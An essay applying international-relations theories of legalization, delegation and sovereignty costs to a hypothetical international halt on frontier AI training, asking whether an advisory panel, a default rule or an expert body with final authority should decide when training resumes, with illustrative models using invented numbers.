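# Sovereignty costs and why states keep security decisions away from international technical bodies

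## Binding rules, delegated authority and shared voting

International technical bodies are organizations of experts that states set up to inspect, measure, set standards and give advice. Governments let some of these experts into their reactors and chemical plants and rely on their reports, but have seldom let them make security decisions that a government must obey. One common explanation is sovereignty costs, the freedom of decision a state loses when it accepts an international obligation or authority. This explanation draws on international relations theories of legalization (how far an arrangement between states works as law) and delegation (how much authority states hand to others).

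Proposals to stop the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence raise the same problem. If several states halted the training of AI systems above a stated level, they would have to settle who could end the halt. Most proposals to limit AI development envision an end to the limits, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), because broad restrictions also deprive the world of AI's benefits. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Even if an agreement sets a restart date, somebody needs the authority to confirm it, or to postpone it if the safety research is late.

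States could allot that authority in at least three ways, and the same expert report could lead to different outcomes under each if governments cannot agree on how to respond. States could appoint an advisory panel, whose experts report on whether training can safely resume, but governments decide whether it does. Deadlock would then leave the halt in place whatever the experts found. States could instead adopt a default rule, under which the experts' conclusion takes effect unless states vote to reject it, so deadlock would put that conclusion into force. Or they could give the expert body final authority, so that its decision binds them whether or not they agree, and they cannot overrule it.

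### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, supplied the usual vocabulary for comparing such arrangements, which they score on three dimensions. Obligation means a rule or commitment legally binds states, so that others can judge their conduct under the procedures and discourse of international law. Precision means the rule unambiguously defines what it requires, authorizes or forbids. Delegation means states have empowered third parties to carry out and interpret the rules, settle disputes and sometimes add new rules. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The scores don't measure how much a rule demands or whether anybody complies with it, so a drastic rule can be much less legalized than a trivial one.

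The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property scores high on obligation, precision and delegation. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise and explicitly not binding. Abbott and colleagues code the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as high in obligation and precision but low in delegation. An AI halt that copied those treaties would start with the same combination.

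A binding treaty can still be easy to leave. Most arms control agreements repeat a clause from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty that lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, and the withdrawing state alone decides whether they have. If a halt agreement included the same clause, even a technical body with final authority could bind a government only for as long as that government chose to stay in the agreement.

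How precisely a treaty is worded affects who controls the decision to resume training. Lawyers distinguish a rule ("do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour") from a standard ("do not drive recklessly"). A halt could end by rule, once a system has passed a list of named tests, or by standard, once training is "safe". Where no third party has authority to interpret the treaty, a vague standard favours the states, because each of them interprets it for itself. Where states have delegated the interpretation, a vague standard gives more authority to whoever interprets it. The United States wanted to avoid a broad delegation at the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, so it pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense". A government wary of AI experts would presumably ask for a detailed list of tests for the same reason. But if one purpose of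 the halt is to find out which tests are worth running, nobody may be able to write that list before the halt begins. Imprecise rules combined with strong delegation, which Abbott and colleagues describe as a common and effective response to uncertainty, also give experts the most discretion.

### Hard law, soft law and a notation for both

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who wrote that article with three others, call law hard when it consists of binding obligations that are precise (or that courts and detailed regulations can make precise) and that delegate authority to interpret and implement them. Law is soft when it is weaker on at least one of these dimensions. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, adopt this definition but report that many legal scholars reject it. Those scholars hold that a text either binds or does not, and some deny that soft law exists. Shaffer and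 Pollack attribute the disagreement to standpoint. A judge reading a signed text must treat it as binding or not, whereas negotiators still writing it can make it bind more or less in many ways. States designing a halt are in the negotiators' position, so the graded definition suits them better.

Shaffer and Pollack report another objection, from Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope, that formal scores obscure how legal norms operate in practice. The objection has some force here, because some governments might find it politically impossible to go ahead if an advisory panel announced that resuming was unsafe, and a delegation score would not show this. The scores still describe what states have formally given up, which is most of what they argue about when they draft a treaty.

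Scholars of legalization abbreviate high obligation, precision and delegation as O, P and D. They use small letters for moderate levels and a dash for a low level, which isn't necessarily zero. For delegation, D means strong powers of adjudication or independent administrative power, d means substantial information gathering, monitoring and nonbinding arbitration, and a dash means a consultative body that helps governments bargain. The 1963 test ban is {O, P, –}. If the halt itself is binding and precise, the three arrangements score roughly as follows.

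| Arrangement | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | {O, P, d} | Experts collect data and monitor, but governments decide. A panel that only hosts discussions would rate a dash. |
| Default rule | {O, P, d} or {O, P, D} | Experts hold independent power for as long as states leave their conclusion alone. |
| Final authority | {O, P, D} | The experts' decision binds. With a vague test for resuming, the code becomes {O, –, D}. |

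The default rule is hard to capture in a single code because its strength depends on how many states must vote to reject the experts' conclusion, and the notation has no letter for that voting threshold.

### Giving authority to an agent and sharing it among states

*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes shared voting from delegated authority. It defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority by member states to an independent body, typically a secretariat. Pooling is joint decision-making by the states themselves, and it is most extensive when a majority can adopt a binding decision that needs no domestic ratification. A state that delegates authority risks the independent body pursuing its own agenda, while a state that pools authority risks being outvoted.

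The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for safety at sea and marine pollution, pools much authority among its member states but delegates little to its staff. Members adopt regulations and conventions by simple majority, each with one vote, which puts it in the top tenth for pooling among the organizations that Hooghe and Marks compared. Its staff of about 300 mostly does secretarial work for committees of governments. Conventions bind once two-thirds of the members have ratified them, and since 1972 the organization has routinely presumed that a member has ratified unless it objects within a set time. Silence therefore counts as consent, as it would under a default rule for AI, but the text comes from governments rather than experts.

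The Andean Community, which five South American countries founded to build a common market, has the opposite balance. Its general secretariat is the sole executive body, drafts most legislation, prepares the whole annual budget and can take a member state to the Andean Court. But the governments make final decisions by consensus, so each keeps its veto. These two organizations are not unusual, since delegation and pooling were almost uncorrelated across the 72 that Hooghe and Marks scored.

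Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, define delegation more broadly, as two or more states authorizing an international body to decide or act on something, and they count a council of states as such a body. On their view, even the veto-holding members of the UN Security Council have delegated something, because they have given the Council the role of approving certain uses of force. The broad definition has some merit, since a state that must follow its neighbours' votes has lost control as surely as one that must follow an expert's ruling. But it doesn't distinguish between these losses, and a government may well accept one and refuse the other.

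The number of votes needed to reject an expert conclusion affects how much control each government keeps over a halt. If ten states take part, the experts might conclude that training may resume, and under a default rule that conclusion stands unless enough states reject it. If rejection takes six votes, a government that thinks the restart reckless needs five allies. If it takes one vote, every government keeps a veto and the conclusion is little more than advice, although a government has to object openly to stop it. If it takes all ten, a single government that wants to resume can protect the conclusion, and the experts have close to final authority. The voting rule also matters when the experts only advise, because governments that then decide by majority could impose a restart on a state that opposes it.

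Actual proposals combine these elements in different ways. Some of the schemes that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reviews build the veto into the hardware. The signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key, without a majority vote or an independent judge. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets up a technical body that can act quickly, but its changes stay in effect only if an Executive Council of states approves them, and each council member has a veto. Deadlock in the council therefore cancels the change, whereas under a default rule it would confirm it. In the notation, the body holds something like D at first and d afterwards. The council can also recall the body's director-general. Bradley and Kelley have this sort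 of control in mind when they warn that the oversight provisions of a delegation in a core area such as security may leave the body hardly any discretion.

### What kind of authority the experts hold

How much authority a body has is a separate matter from what the authority is for. Bradley and Kelley list eight types that states can grant:

- legislative: to create or amend treaties, or issue binding directives
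- adjudicative: to decide disputes, whether or not the decision binds
- regulatory: to make administrative rules that implement, interpret or fill gaps in existing obligations
- monitoring and enforcement: to check that states comply, or press them to
- agenda-setting: to control formally which proposals states consider
- research and advice: to gather information and perhaps make recommendations, which by definition never bind
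- policy implementation: to spend money and run agreed programmes
- redelegation: to pass authority on to another body

One body often holds several of these kinds of authority at once, so it is easy to mistake advice for regulation. For example, a technical body that tests AI systems during the halt is doing research and giving advice when it reports that a new safety method works. If the treaty also lets it amend the annex that lists forbidden training runs, and it does so because of that report, it is exercising regulatory authority. Unlike the report, which states a finding, the amendment is a decision that changes what states must or may do. A government can trust the finding completely and still object to the experts making the decision.

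States can also turn advice into something close to regulation without changing the expert body that gives it. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food-standards body that the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization established in the 1960s, issues non-binding standards. Bradley and Kelley recount how a later World Trade Organization agreement turned these standards into presumptive rules. A state that wants stricter regulations than the Codex must now produce scientific evidence that they are necessary to protect against a risk, and the European Union lost a case about hormones in beef on this issue. A panel whose founding text calls it advisory could gain power over a restart in the same way if another agreement attached consequences to its reports.

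It is debatable whether ending a halt on training would count as regulation or legislation. Bradley and Kelley classify the power to authorize otherwise illegal conduct as legislative, citing the Security Council's power to permit the use of force. A body that lifts a ban on training does something similar. But Bradley and Kelley classify changes to a treaty's annexes and schedules as regulatory, and they concede that the boundary is uncertain. The distinction matters within each country because domestic law may require a particular procedure for new treaty commitments. If the treaty forbids training outright and empowers experts to lift the ban, a parliament could reasonably say that its government has given away legislative power. If the treaty puts the training limit in an annex that experts can revise, the government can describe the same restart as a routine update to a rule that parliament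 has already approved.

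## What sovereignty costs are and what raises them

Scholars disagree about which losses of freedom count as sovereignty costs. In a 2000 article on why states joined the European Convention on Human Rights, the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik defined a sovereignty cost as "the surrender of national discretion". Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal use the term more broadly. In a passage quoted by Bradley and Kelley, they describe costs that range from a different outcome on a particular issue, to the loss of authority over a whole issue area, to deeper encroachments on the state itself.

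At the low end of this range, a government under an AI halt might want to resume training in spring but have to wait until autumn because the experts want more tests. Further up, it would no longer decide anything about frontier training. At the high end, international officials might give orders to its ministries or run its data centres.

Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, objects that the low end is too broad. Any treaty that changes what a state does leads to a different outcome, so every effective treaty would carry a sovereignty cost. Bradley and Kelley avoid this problem by counting a loss of autonomy and a less welcome policy as separate costs. If a government's own scientists agree with the international experts, the experts' decision doesn't give it a less welcome policy, but the government has still lost the authority to decide otherwise.

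Hathaway goes further and argues that an agreement that delegates nothing probably imposes little or no sovereignty cost. That seems too narrow for an AI halt, because a treaty that banned training above a stated level would take away a choice governments now have, even if it set up no international body. Moravcsik's definition covers this case without counting every disappointing outcome as a loss of sovereignty.

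### Which kind of sovereignty is at stake

The word "sovereignty" has several meanings, and a treaty can reduce a state's sovereignty in one sense while increasing it in another. The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguishes four:

- domestic sovereignty: how a state organizes authority within its borders, and how much control it has there
- interdependence sovereignty: control over what crosses those borders, such as goods, people, pollutants and diseases
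- international legal sovereignty: standing as a state among other states, with the capacity to make treaties
- Westphalian sovereignty: the exclusion of outsiders from authority inside the state

People who complain about delegation are usually objecting to a loss of Westphalian sovereignty. An AI halt would cause some of that loss, but it could also strengthen the state. To carry out a halt, a government might need new powers to license and inspect its AI companies, which would increase its domestic control. It would also gain some influence over AI systems that foreign companies train, which it can't stop by itself even if they affect its citizens.

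If experts with final authority decide whether training can restart, the kind of sovereignty a government loses also depends on their decision. If they rule that training must stay stopped, they restrict the government's own laboratories, and it loses Westphalian sovereignty. If they rule that training may resume, the government can still forbid it at home but can no longer hold other countries to the halt, so it loses part of the interdependence sovereignty that the halt had given it.

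### What makes the cost higher or lower

Bradley and Kelley relate the size of sovereignty costs to the legal effect of a body's decisions, the body's independence, the issue area, and what the state would have done without the agreement.

Legal effect depends on whether decisions are binding and whether anybody can enforce them. The UN Security Council ranks high on both because it can back binding resolutions with sanctions or force. World Trade Organization rulings are also binding, but the state that won the case can enforce them only by threatening sanctions, so their effect is somewhat weaker. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ranks lower still. Its judgments are binding, but it has no direct means of enforcing them, and as of 2008 the Security Council had never enforced one.

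An expert body with final authority over an AI halt could fall anywhere on this scale. If the other members had to cut off chip supplies to a state that trained in defiance of a ruling, the sovereignty cost to that state would be far higher than if they could only protest. The cost would rise again if national courts applied the rulings directly, because the government would then have to answer to its own judges. National courts can also lower the cost by interpreting a delegation as non-binding, as an American appeals court did with one international delegation in 2006 to avoid what it saw as constitutional problems.

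Advice can also impose sovereignty costs. In May 2006 the UN committee that monitors the treaty against torture called on the United States to close its detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, and this nonbinding call received a lot of attention. But governments would face some of this pressure even without delegation. Guzman and Landsidle (2008) point out in *The Myth of International Delegation* that a state could leave the United Nations and still face criticism in the General Assembly. By the same reasoning, an advisory panel on AI imposes a sovereignty cost only to the extent that its official standing adds to the pressure independent scientists would put on governments anyway.

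A more independent body has higher sovereignty costs because its members are less able to keep its decisions close to what they want. Independence depends on the controls that states retain, such as those over staff and money, and these controls don't protect every member equally. At the World Bank, the United States has strong controls and some other countries have weak ones. If two or three governments funded an AI body and chose most of its experts, its final authority would carry lower sovereignty costs for them than for other members.

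Sovereignty costs also vary with the subject. Bradley and Kelley consider them highest when a decision affects a state's territory or its relations with its own citizens, and particularly high for security, because it concerns the preservation of the state. The costs are higher for subjects that states have traditionally regulated at home, such as criminal punishment and family relationships, than for international waters or outer space, which no state originally controlled. AI training doesn't fit neatly into either group, because companies do it under national law in data centres on national territory, but governments have little tradition of regulating it.

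Sovereignty costs are lower when the mandate is narrow. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, covers far less than the World Trade Organization. A government that gave experts authority over a single AI training threshold would give up less control than one that gave them authority over AI policy in general.

### States with and without AI developers

According to Bradley and Kelley, the most important differences in sovereignty costs between states come from what each state would have done without the agreement. In theory, Iran and the Dominican Republic can accept the same restrictions on developing nuclear weapons by delegating authority to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. But the Dominican Republic has neither the ability to build such weapons nor any interest in doing so, so it gives up nothing it would have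 used. The same commitment has much higher sovereignty costs for Iran. Likewise, the International Criminal Court imposes lower sovereignty costs on states that, unlike the United States, don't regularly engage in significant military operations.

The comparison also applies to AI. Suppose one state has companies ready to begin a frontier training run and another has none. If both give experts final authority over a restart, the state with developers loses control of a decision that could affect its industry and military position for years. The other state gives up a right it couldn't have exercised. It may even gain influence, because under a halt it might help choose the experts or vote on their conclusions, while without a treaty nobody would have to ask its government before starting a frontier run. States without developers are therefore likely to accept strong expert authority fairly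 readily, while states with developers are likely to insist on an advisory panel.

This analogy has limits. A state that has no frontier developers today may hope to have some in ten years, and a long halt could end that prospect. For states that do have developers, the sovereignty costs depend partly on how far they agree with each other. Bradley and Kelley argue that delegation has lower sovereignty costs when states want similar things, because the body is then less likely to do something that one of them strongly opposes. If Washington and Beijing both feared losing control of an AI system, each might find it easier to leave the judgement to experts than if one of them thought the danger exaggerated.

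### Whether consent removes the cost

A state that delegates authority exercises its international legal sovereignty but still loses some Westphalian sovereignty. Bradley and Kelley warn that the term "sovereignty costs" can mislead, since the capacity to make binding international agreements is a recognized legal attribute of sovereignty. But using that capacity can limit a state's later choices, just as someone who freely signs an employment contract is then obliged to work. A government that signs a treaty giving experts final authority has less freedom when they rule against it.

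Hathaway's argument is stronger because it also covers what happens after a state signs. She is answering the "New Sovereigntists", legal scholars who claim that international law takes too much power from domestic lawmakers. She replies that in most delegations states can revoke the authority they have granted, so they never really come under outside control. For example, a member of the World Trade Organization can withdraw, so in her view it hasn't meaningfully lost sovereignty.

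She also identifies four situations in which consent doesn't fully solve the problem, and an AI halt could involve all of them:

- **The people who consent may not be the usual lawmakers.** In the United States, a president can ratify a treaty with the approval of two-thirds of the Senate and without the House of Representatives. The president and the Senate could therefore give experts a decision that the House wanted to keep.
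- **Governments change.** A treaty binds later governments whatever they think of it. In the Plan A scenario, at least two American presidential elections would probably fall between the agreement and the restart.
- **The body may do more than its founders expected.** The European Court of Justice ruled that European law takes priority over national law and that individuals can rely on it in national courts, although the founding treaty provided for neither. An AI body that began by judging whether training was safe could come to judge which products companies may sell.
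- **A weak state may be unable to afford to refuse.** This could happen if a state that stayed out of the halt lost access to advanced chips. Hathaway doesn't regard all such pressure as coercion, however. If Mexico joined the North American Free Trade Agreement only because staying outside would have been worse, she argues, nobody made an improper threat against it.

Hathaway believes that states can reduce most of these problems by changing their own rules for approving treaties, insisting on withdrawal clauses and renegotiating when a body goes too far. She concludes that the conflict between delegation and sovereignty is real but vastly overstated.

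Much of this depends on whether a state can safely leave. If a state with frontier developers left an AI halt to escape one unwelcome ruling, the halt itself might collapse, because its rivals would probably resume training too. The more a government valued the halt, the more likely it would be to find leaving worse than obeying, even if it had every legal right to leave. Hathaway partly allows for this, noting that concern for reputation may keep states in treaties they no longer support. She recalls the international uproar when the United States "unsigned" the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. She makes a good case that states choose their sovereignty costs and can limit them, but those costs could still be large in a treaty that no major party can safely leave.

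### How much authority states have really delegated

Guzman and Landsidle object that states have delegated too little to cause much worry. They adopt Bradley and Kelley's very broad definition of delegation, so that nobody can accuse them of excluding problem cases by definition, and examine the examples that critics cite most often. They find only two conspicuous grants of legislative or decision-making power, to the European Union and to the Security Council. Nearly all the others are narrow, highly technical or subject to strong safeguards. For example, the International Monetary Fund's founding articles can be amended by three-fifths of its members with 85 percent of the votes, but changing a member's right to withdraw requires the consent of all members.

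They also cite data that the political scientist Barbara Koremenos collected on nearly a hundred international agreements. None let a third party make rules beyond those in the text. Seven let the member states do so, in some cases perhaps only by unanimous consent.

This evidence is fairly convincing about formal powers, but less so about how organizations work in practice. Guzman and Landsidle are reassured that members of the World Trade Organization had never tried to use its majority voting rules and decided by consensus instead, which gives every state a veto. Hathaway reports that the most powerful members often dominate this process informally, and that others may have to accept changes they don't fully endorse. A weak member can lose some of its discretion this way even though it formally keeps its veto.

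The rarity of delegation also doesn't show that sovereignty costs are low. If they were, states would presumably delegate more often, given the large gains that Guzman and Landsidle themselves see in it. They remark that the real mystery about international courts is why states delegate to them "so rarely and so cautiously". The article is a good reply to people who think that states have already given away a great deal, but it leaves open whether high sovereignty costs are the reason they have given away so little.

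### Whether the term explains refusals

Saying that a government refused to let an international body decide something because the sovereignty costs were too high is circular if the refusal is the only evidence of those costs. To avoid this, a researcher has to estimate the costs from other facts, such as what a state is able to do or what subject the body covers, and then check whether the states with the highest estimates are the ones that refuse. Bradley and Kelley wrote in 2008 that studies explaining why states take part in delegation were lacking.

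Some of the best evidence comes from states that accept a treaty's duties but resist giving an outside court authority over disputes about them. The Genocide Convention of 1948 lets any party take a dispute about it to the International Court of Justice. Hathaway notes that many states rejected this provision when they ratified the convention, or insisted that the court could hear a dispute only with their express consent. These states accepted the convention's duties, so dislike of those duties is unlikely to be the main reason they limited the court's role. They may, however, have distrusted this particular court rather than outside judges in general.

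A state may also change its mind about an agreement when the sovereignty cost rises. In the late 1960s the United States agreed that the same court could decide disputes under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which mostly concerns matters between states, such as the immunity of consuls. One provision gives foreigners a right to certain information when the police arrest them, and from the late 1990s the court relied on it to decide cases about American death penalty procedure. The United States withdrew from the court's jurisdiction over such disputes in 2005. The treaty had not changed, but the court was now deciding cases about criminal punishment, which Bradley and Kelley list among the subjects with high sovereignty costs. The timing supports their account, although the United States had also just lost a case and may have left simply because it disliked losing.

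A state's efforts to escape an authority also suggest how high the sovereignty costs of accepting it would be. The United States pressed more than a hundred countries into agreements that shield its citizens from the International Criminal Court, and members of the court that refused could lose American military and economic aid. This fits the prediction that the court imposes higher sovereignty costs on states with large military operations. But the American government may have cared much more about protecting particular soldiers and officials from prosecution than about keeping the authority to judge them.

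A general aversion to delegation could also explain some refusals, and Bradley and Kelley suggest that some states may be more averse than others. A government with this aversion should refuse outside authority even where it would lose little, while one that weighs sovereignty costs should accept some bodies and refuse others. The United States seems closer to the second kind, since it accepts binding rulings from the World Trade Organization but not from the International Criminal Court. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sovereignty costs, because the United States also gains a lot from trade agreements and may expect to gain little from the criminal court.

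Negotiations over an AI halt could provide a cleaner test. Before governments announced their positions, researchers could rank states by their frontier developers and computing capacity, and predict that those near the top would most resist giving an international body final authority. Negotiators could also show each government two drafts with the same experts and inspections, one making the experts' conclusion binding and the other making it advisory. A government that accepts only the advisory draft is objecting to losing the final decision. If it rejects both, it probably has another concern, such as foreign inspectors in its data centres. If the states with the most developers readily accepted the binding draft while states with none refused it, sovereignty costs would be a poor explanation.

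## When a state gains by letting experts decide

Sovereignty costs can explain why a government refuses to let experts decide, but predicting when it will agree also requires knowing what it gains. Most political scientists start from principal-agent theory, which they borrowed from economics. In this theory, a principal grants an agent authority to act on its behalf, as a client does with a lawyer. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006) applied the theory to international organizations in *Delegation under anarchy*, treating member states as the principals and the organizations as agents with interests of their own.

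Their definition of delegation is narrower than Bradley and Kelley's, because the principal must be able to take the authority back as well as grant it. If the US Congress lets the president design environmental regulations and can later revoke that power, it is his principal for that task. Its power to impeach him doesn't by itself make it his principal. Experts with final authority over an AI halt would still be agents in this sense, because governments acting together could amend the treaty or dissolve the body, even though they could not overrule a particular decision.

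States can cooperate without an agent by carrying out agreed policies themselves, as they did when they reduced nuclear arsenals under the START treaties and restricted ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. An agent is worth adding if it does something that governments can't do as well on their own. It can employ specialists whom many states could not afford separately, fill gaps in a treaty, settle disputes between members, and suggest compromises when negotiators are stuck. It can also make a government's promise more believable, or make a policy harder for the next government to reverse.

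### What can go wrong and how states keep control

Experts may use their authority in ways that governments dislike. Hawkins and colleagues call this agency slack and distinguish two forms. Shirking means making too little effort, as an AI body would if it approved a restart after cursory tests. Slippage means moving policy towards what the experts prefer. For example, staff who are more cautious than the governments, or whose jobs would end with the halt, might keep finding reasons for another round of tests.

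Governments have several ways to limit slack:

- mandate: the treaty lists what the experts may decide and which tests they must use
- appointment: governments choose the experts and decide whether they serve another term
- reporting: the experts publish their data and reasoning, and outsiders check them
- budget: governments can cut the body's funds
- override: a set number of governments can reject or change a decision
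- exit: a government can leave the agreement

All of these ways of controlling experts have drawbacks. A detailed mandate goes out of date, and experts who hope for another term may avoid offending the governments that appoint them. Supervision takes money and time even when the agent is sincere, so Hawkins and colleagues count it, along with slack, as an agency loss. Sovereignty costs come on top of these losses.

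Experts can have less freedom in practice than their formal mandate gives them. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but they had little autonomy in practice because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for specific results. Experts under an AI halt could likewise be free to choose their tests and still find it very hard to announce an unwelcome result.

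### Many governments acting as one principal

An international body usually answers to many governments, which have to agree before they can use most of their controls over it. Suppose three governments would like AI training to restart after 12, 24 and 36 months, and each prefers dates closer to its own. If changing the experts' date requires a unanimous vote, the experts can choose any date between 12 and 36 months and keep it, because every change would make at least one government worse off. If a majority can change the date, two of the three governments will always vote to move it towards 24 months, and the experts' preference hardly matters.

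Disagreement has the opposite effect if the experts need permission to act. Epstein and O'Halloran (2008), in *Sovereignty and Delegation in International Organizations*, consider an organization that can change policy only if the change leaves no veto-holding member worse off. The further apart these members' preferences are, the fewer changes they will all accept, and the less discretion the organization has.

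Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less when their preferences diverge more, and when voting rules don't match the distribution of power. An AI treaty would have this mismatch if it gave a state with frontier developers the same vote as a state with none. A related prediction, that states give less discretion to agents who disagree with them, doesn't always hold. Officials of existing organizations often help states design new ones, and *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) reports that these officials gain discretion even when they openly oppose what the states want.

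### When advice is enough

A government that lacks information may be able to get it without giving up the decision. The following illustrative example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a government has planned how long an AI halt should last, but safety research may run ahead of schedule or behind it. The government cares about the margin of safety when training restarts, which is the number of months it adds to the planned halt plus the number by which research is ahead (negative if it is behind). The government controls the length of the halt but doesn't know how far ahead research is, which is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 months. It wants a margin of zero because waiting longer has drawbacks. The experts can observe the shock, but they are more cautious and want a margin of 2 months. The government's loss is the square of the margin, so large errors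 count heavily.

| Who decides | What happens | Government's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The government, without information | It keeps to the plan, and the margin varies with the shock | 9 |
| The experts | They offset the shock and add 2 months | 4 |
| The government, after a truthful report | It offsets the shock exactly | 0 |

A state does better by letting experts decide than by deciding in ignorance, as long as the experts' bias is smaller than the standard deviation of the shock, which is 3 months. But truthful advice is better still, so a need for information alone is a reason to appoint an advisory panel rather than give experts final authority.

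Biased experts have a reason to exaggerate. If research is on schedule, they want the halt to last 2 months longer, and they can get this by reporting that research is 2 months behind. A government that expects this will discount the report, and the experts will then exaggerate more. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when biased experts face no penalty for what they say and nobody can verify it, they can credibly make only vague statements, which get vaguer as the bias grows.

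Their method gives exact limits if every shock between about 5.2 months behind schedule and 5.2 months ahead is equally likely, which keeps the standard deviation at 3. Experts with a bias of 2 months can then credibly tell the government only whether research is more than 4 months ahead. With this report, the government's expected loss is 6.25, compared with 9 if it decides without information and 4 if it lets the experts decide. If the bias exceeds about 2.6 months, the experts cannot credibly report anything, so consulting them does not reduce the government's expected loss.

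The argument for taking only advice from experts depends on whether governments can check that advice. If the experts publish test results that national scientists can repeat, they have little room to exaggerate, and the government's loss can be close to zero. If the report rests mainly on the experts' judgement, a government could do better by letting them decide, provided their bias is modest. A narrow mandate would help in that case. If the treaty prevented the experts from adding more than 3.2 months to the halt, the government's expected loss would fall from 4 to about 3, because they could not extend the halt too far when research is very late.

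### What a binding decision adds

Even truthful advice doesn't help a government that expects its rival to ignore it. If a panel can only advise, each government could resume training whenever it liked, and one that expected the other to resume first would have good reason to hurry. A body with final authority over when training resumes could let both governments wait.

A second illustrative example, also with invented numbers, shows when they would accept such a body. Two states have frontier developers. If they race, a state wins with probability *r* and gets a payoff of 4, or loses and gets 0, so it expects 4*r*. If a body with final authority decides when both may restart, each state gets 3 minus its sovereignty cost, *K*. Before sovereignty costs, the two states together get 6 under the body and only 4 from the race, which wastes resources and may cause accidents. A state therefore accepts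 the body if 3 − *K* is greater than 4*r*, or

*r* < (3 − *K*) / 4

The size of *K* depends on the factors in the previous section, such as how independent the body is and what the state could do without the agreement.

| Situation | Race | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals (*r* = 0.5), *K* = 0.6 | 2.0 each | 2.4 each | Both accept |
| Equal rivals (*r* = 0.5), *K* = 1.2 | 2.0 each | 1.8 each | Both refuse |
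| Both believe *r* = 0.7, *K* = 0.6 | 2.8 each, as they see it | 2.4 each | Both refuse |
| Leader (*r* = 0.65) and follower (*r* = 0.35), *K* = 0.6 | 2.6 and 1.4 | 2.4 each | Only the follower accepts |

When the sovereignty cost *K* is 0.6, a state accepts the body if its chance of winning is below 0.6. When *K* is 1.2, the limit falls to 0.45, so two equal rivals are right to refuse, because the sovereignty cost exceeds each state's gain from avoiding the race. Rivals may also refuse when *K* is 0.6 if each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning. At least one of them must be wrong, since their chances can't add up to more than 100 percent, and if they are equal, each gives up 0.4 by refusing. Better information about the rival's capabilities could therefore change their decision even if sovereignty costs stayed the same.

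If the leader refuses, the follower could compensate it for joining, perhaps with access to chips or markets. The follower gains 1.0 from the agreement and the leader loses only 0.2, so in principle compensation could leave both better off. But the leader would want to exaggerate how well it could do alone. *How Uncertainty About Outside Options Impedes International Cooperation* analyses a similar problem, in which states that would lose little from deep cooperation pretend to be vulnerable in order to receive compensation or avoid providing it. This misrepresentation can prevent an agreement even when the gains are large enough to compensate every loser.

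The race example doesn't assume the experts know more than the governments. The body is useful because it changes what each government expects its rival to do. Mookherjee's *Delegation as Commitment* finds a similar benefit in domestic tax policy. A government may promise audits but be unable to prove that it will carry them out in detail, and once people have filed honest returns it has little reason to pay for them. It does better if it gives the decision to a manager and rewards him according to publicly observable totals, even if he knows no more than the government does. Committing itself to the same totals while keeping the authority works less well.

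A government also has to keep preferring the agreement to racing while the halt lasts. Suppose two equal rivals accept the body at *K* = 0.6, and secret research or better chips later raise one state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65. Racing is then worth 2.6 to that state and staying 2.4, so it leaves if there is no penalty. If leaving reduced its payoff by 0.5, for example because other members would stop selling it chips, it would stay until its chance of winning passed about 0.72.

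### The least willing member sets the limit

Members' ability to leave also limits what a body can do while they stay. Epstein and O'Halloran's first example is UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organization, which the United States left in 1984 and Britain left a year later. Both had denounced a 1980 UNESCO report as an attack on press freedom. UNESCO then toned down its rhetoric and reorganized, and both countries eventually returned.

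In one model, an organization announces how demanding its common policy will be, and each state then decides whether to join. Members benefit more when there are more of them and when the policy is more demanding, as with a free-trade agreement that covers more countries and cuts more tariffs. A state joins if it would do no worse as a member than by setting its own policy. Cooperation is easier when the shared benefits are large and when states want similar things.

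If the benefits are very large, the organization can demand as much as it likes. If they are moderate, it can demand only as much as the least willing member it wants to keep will accept. Epstein and O'Halloran call this member the "biggest weakest link". It bears the highest sovereignty costs because the common policy is furthest from what it would choose alone, but it also has the most power. If this member becomes slightly less willing, the organization has to relax the policy. The most enthusiastic members lack this influence because they would stay anyway. A state that asks for too much may lose this power, since beyond some point the organization does better without that state.

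An AI halt could collapse if a state with leading developers left, so the most reluctant of these states would largely determine how strict the experts overseeing the halt could be. Even if a treaty gave the experts final authority over every restart, they would know that one more refusal could make that state leave. In the model, the organization avoids provoking an exit that would weaken cooperation overall.

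Epstein and O'Halloran define a sovereignty cost as the distance between the policy a state adopts as a member and the one it would choose alone. Their definition leaves out the loss of autonomy, which Bradley and Kelley count separately. That loss could be large for security decisions, so their model may overstate how willing states are to delegate.

### Uncertainty about what other states want

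*International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* (Awad and Riquelme, 2024) studies two states that are unsure of each other's preferences. Both want their policies to match, but each wants the shared policy to be close to the one it prefers. Each knows its own needs best and can exaggerate them, so it has to spend money to be believed. France, for example, promoted its colour television standard abroad with subsidies, exhibitions and demonstrations, which may have shown other countries how much it cared.

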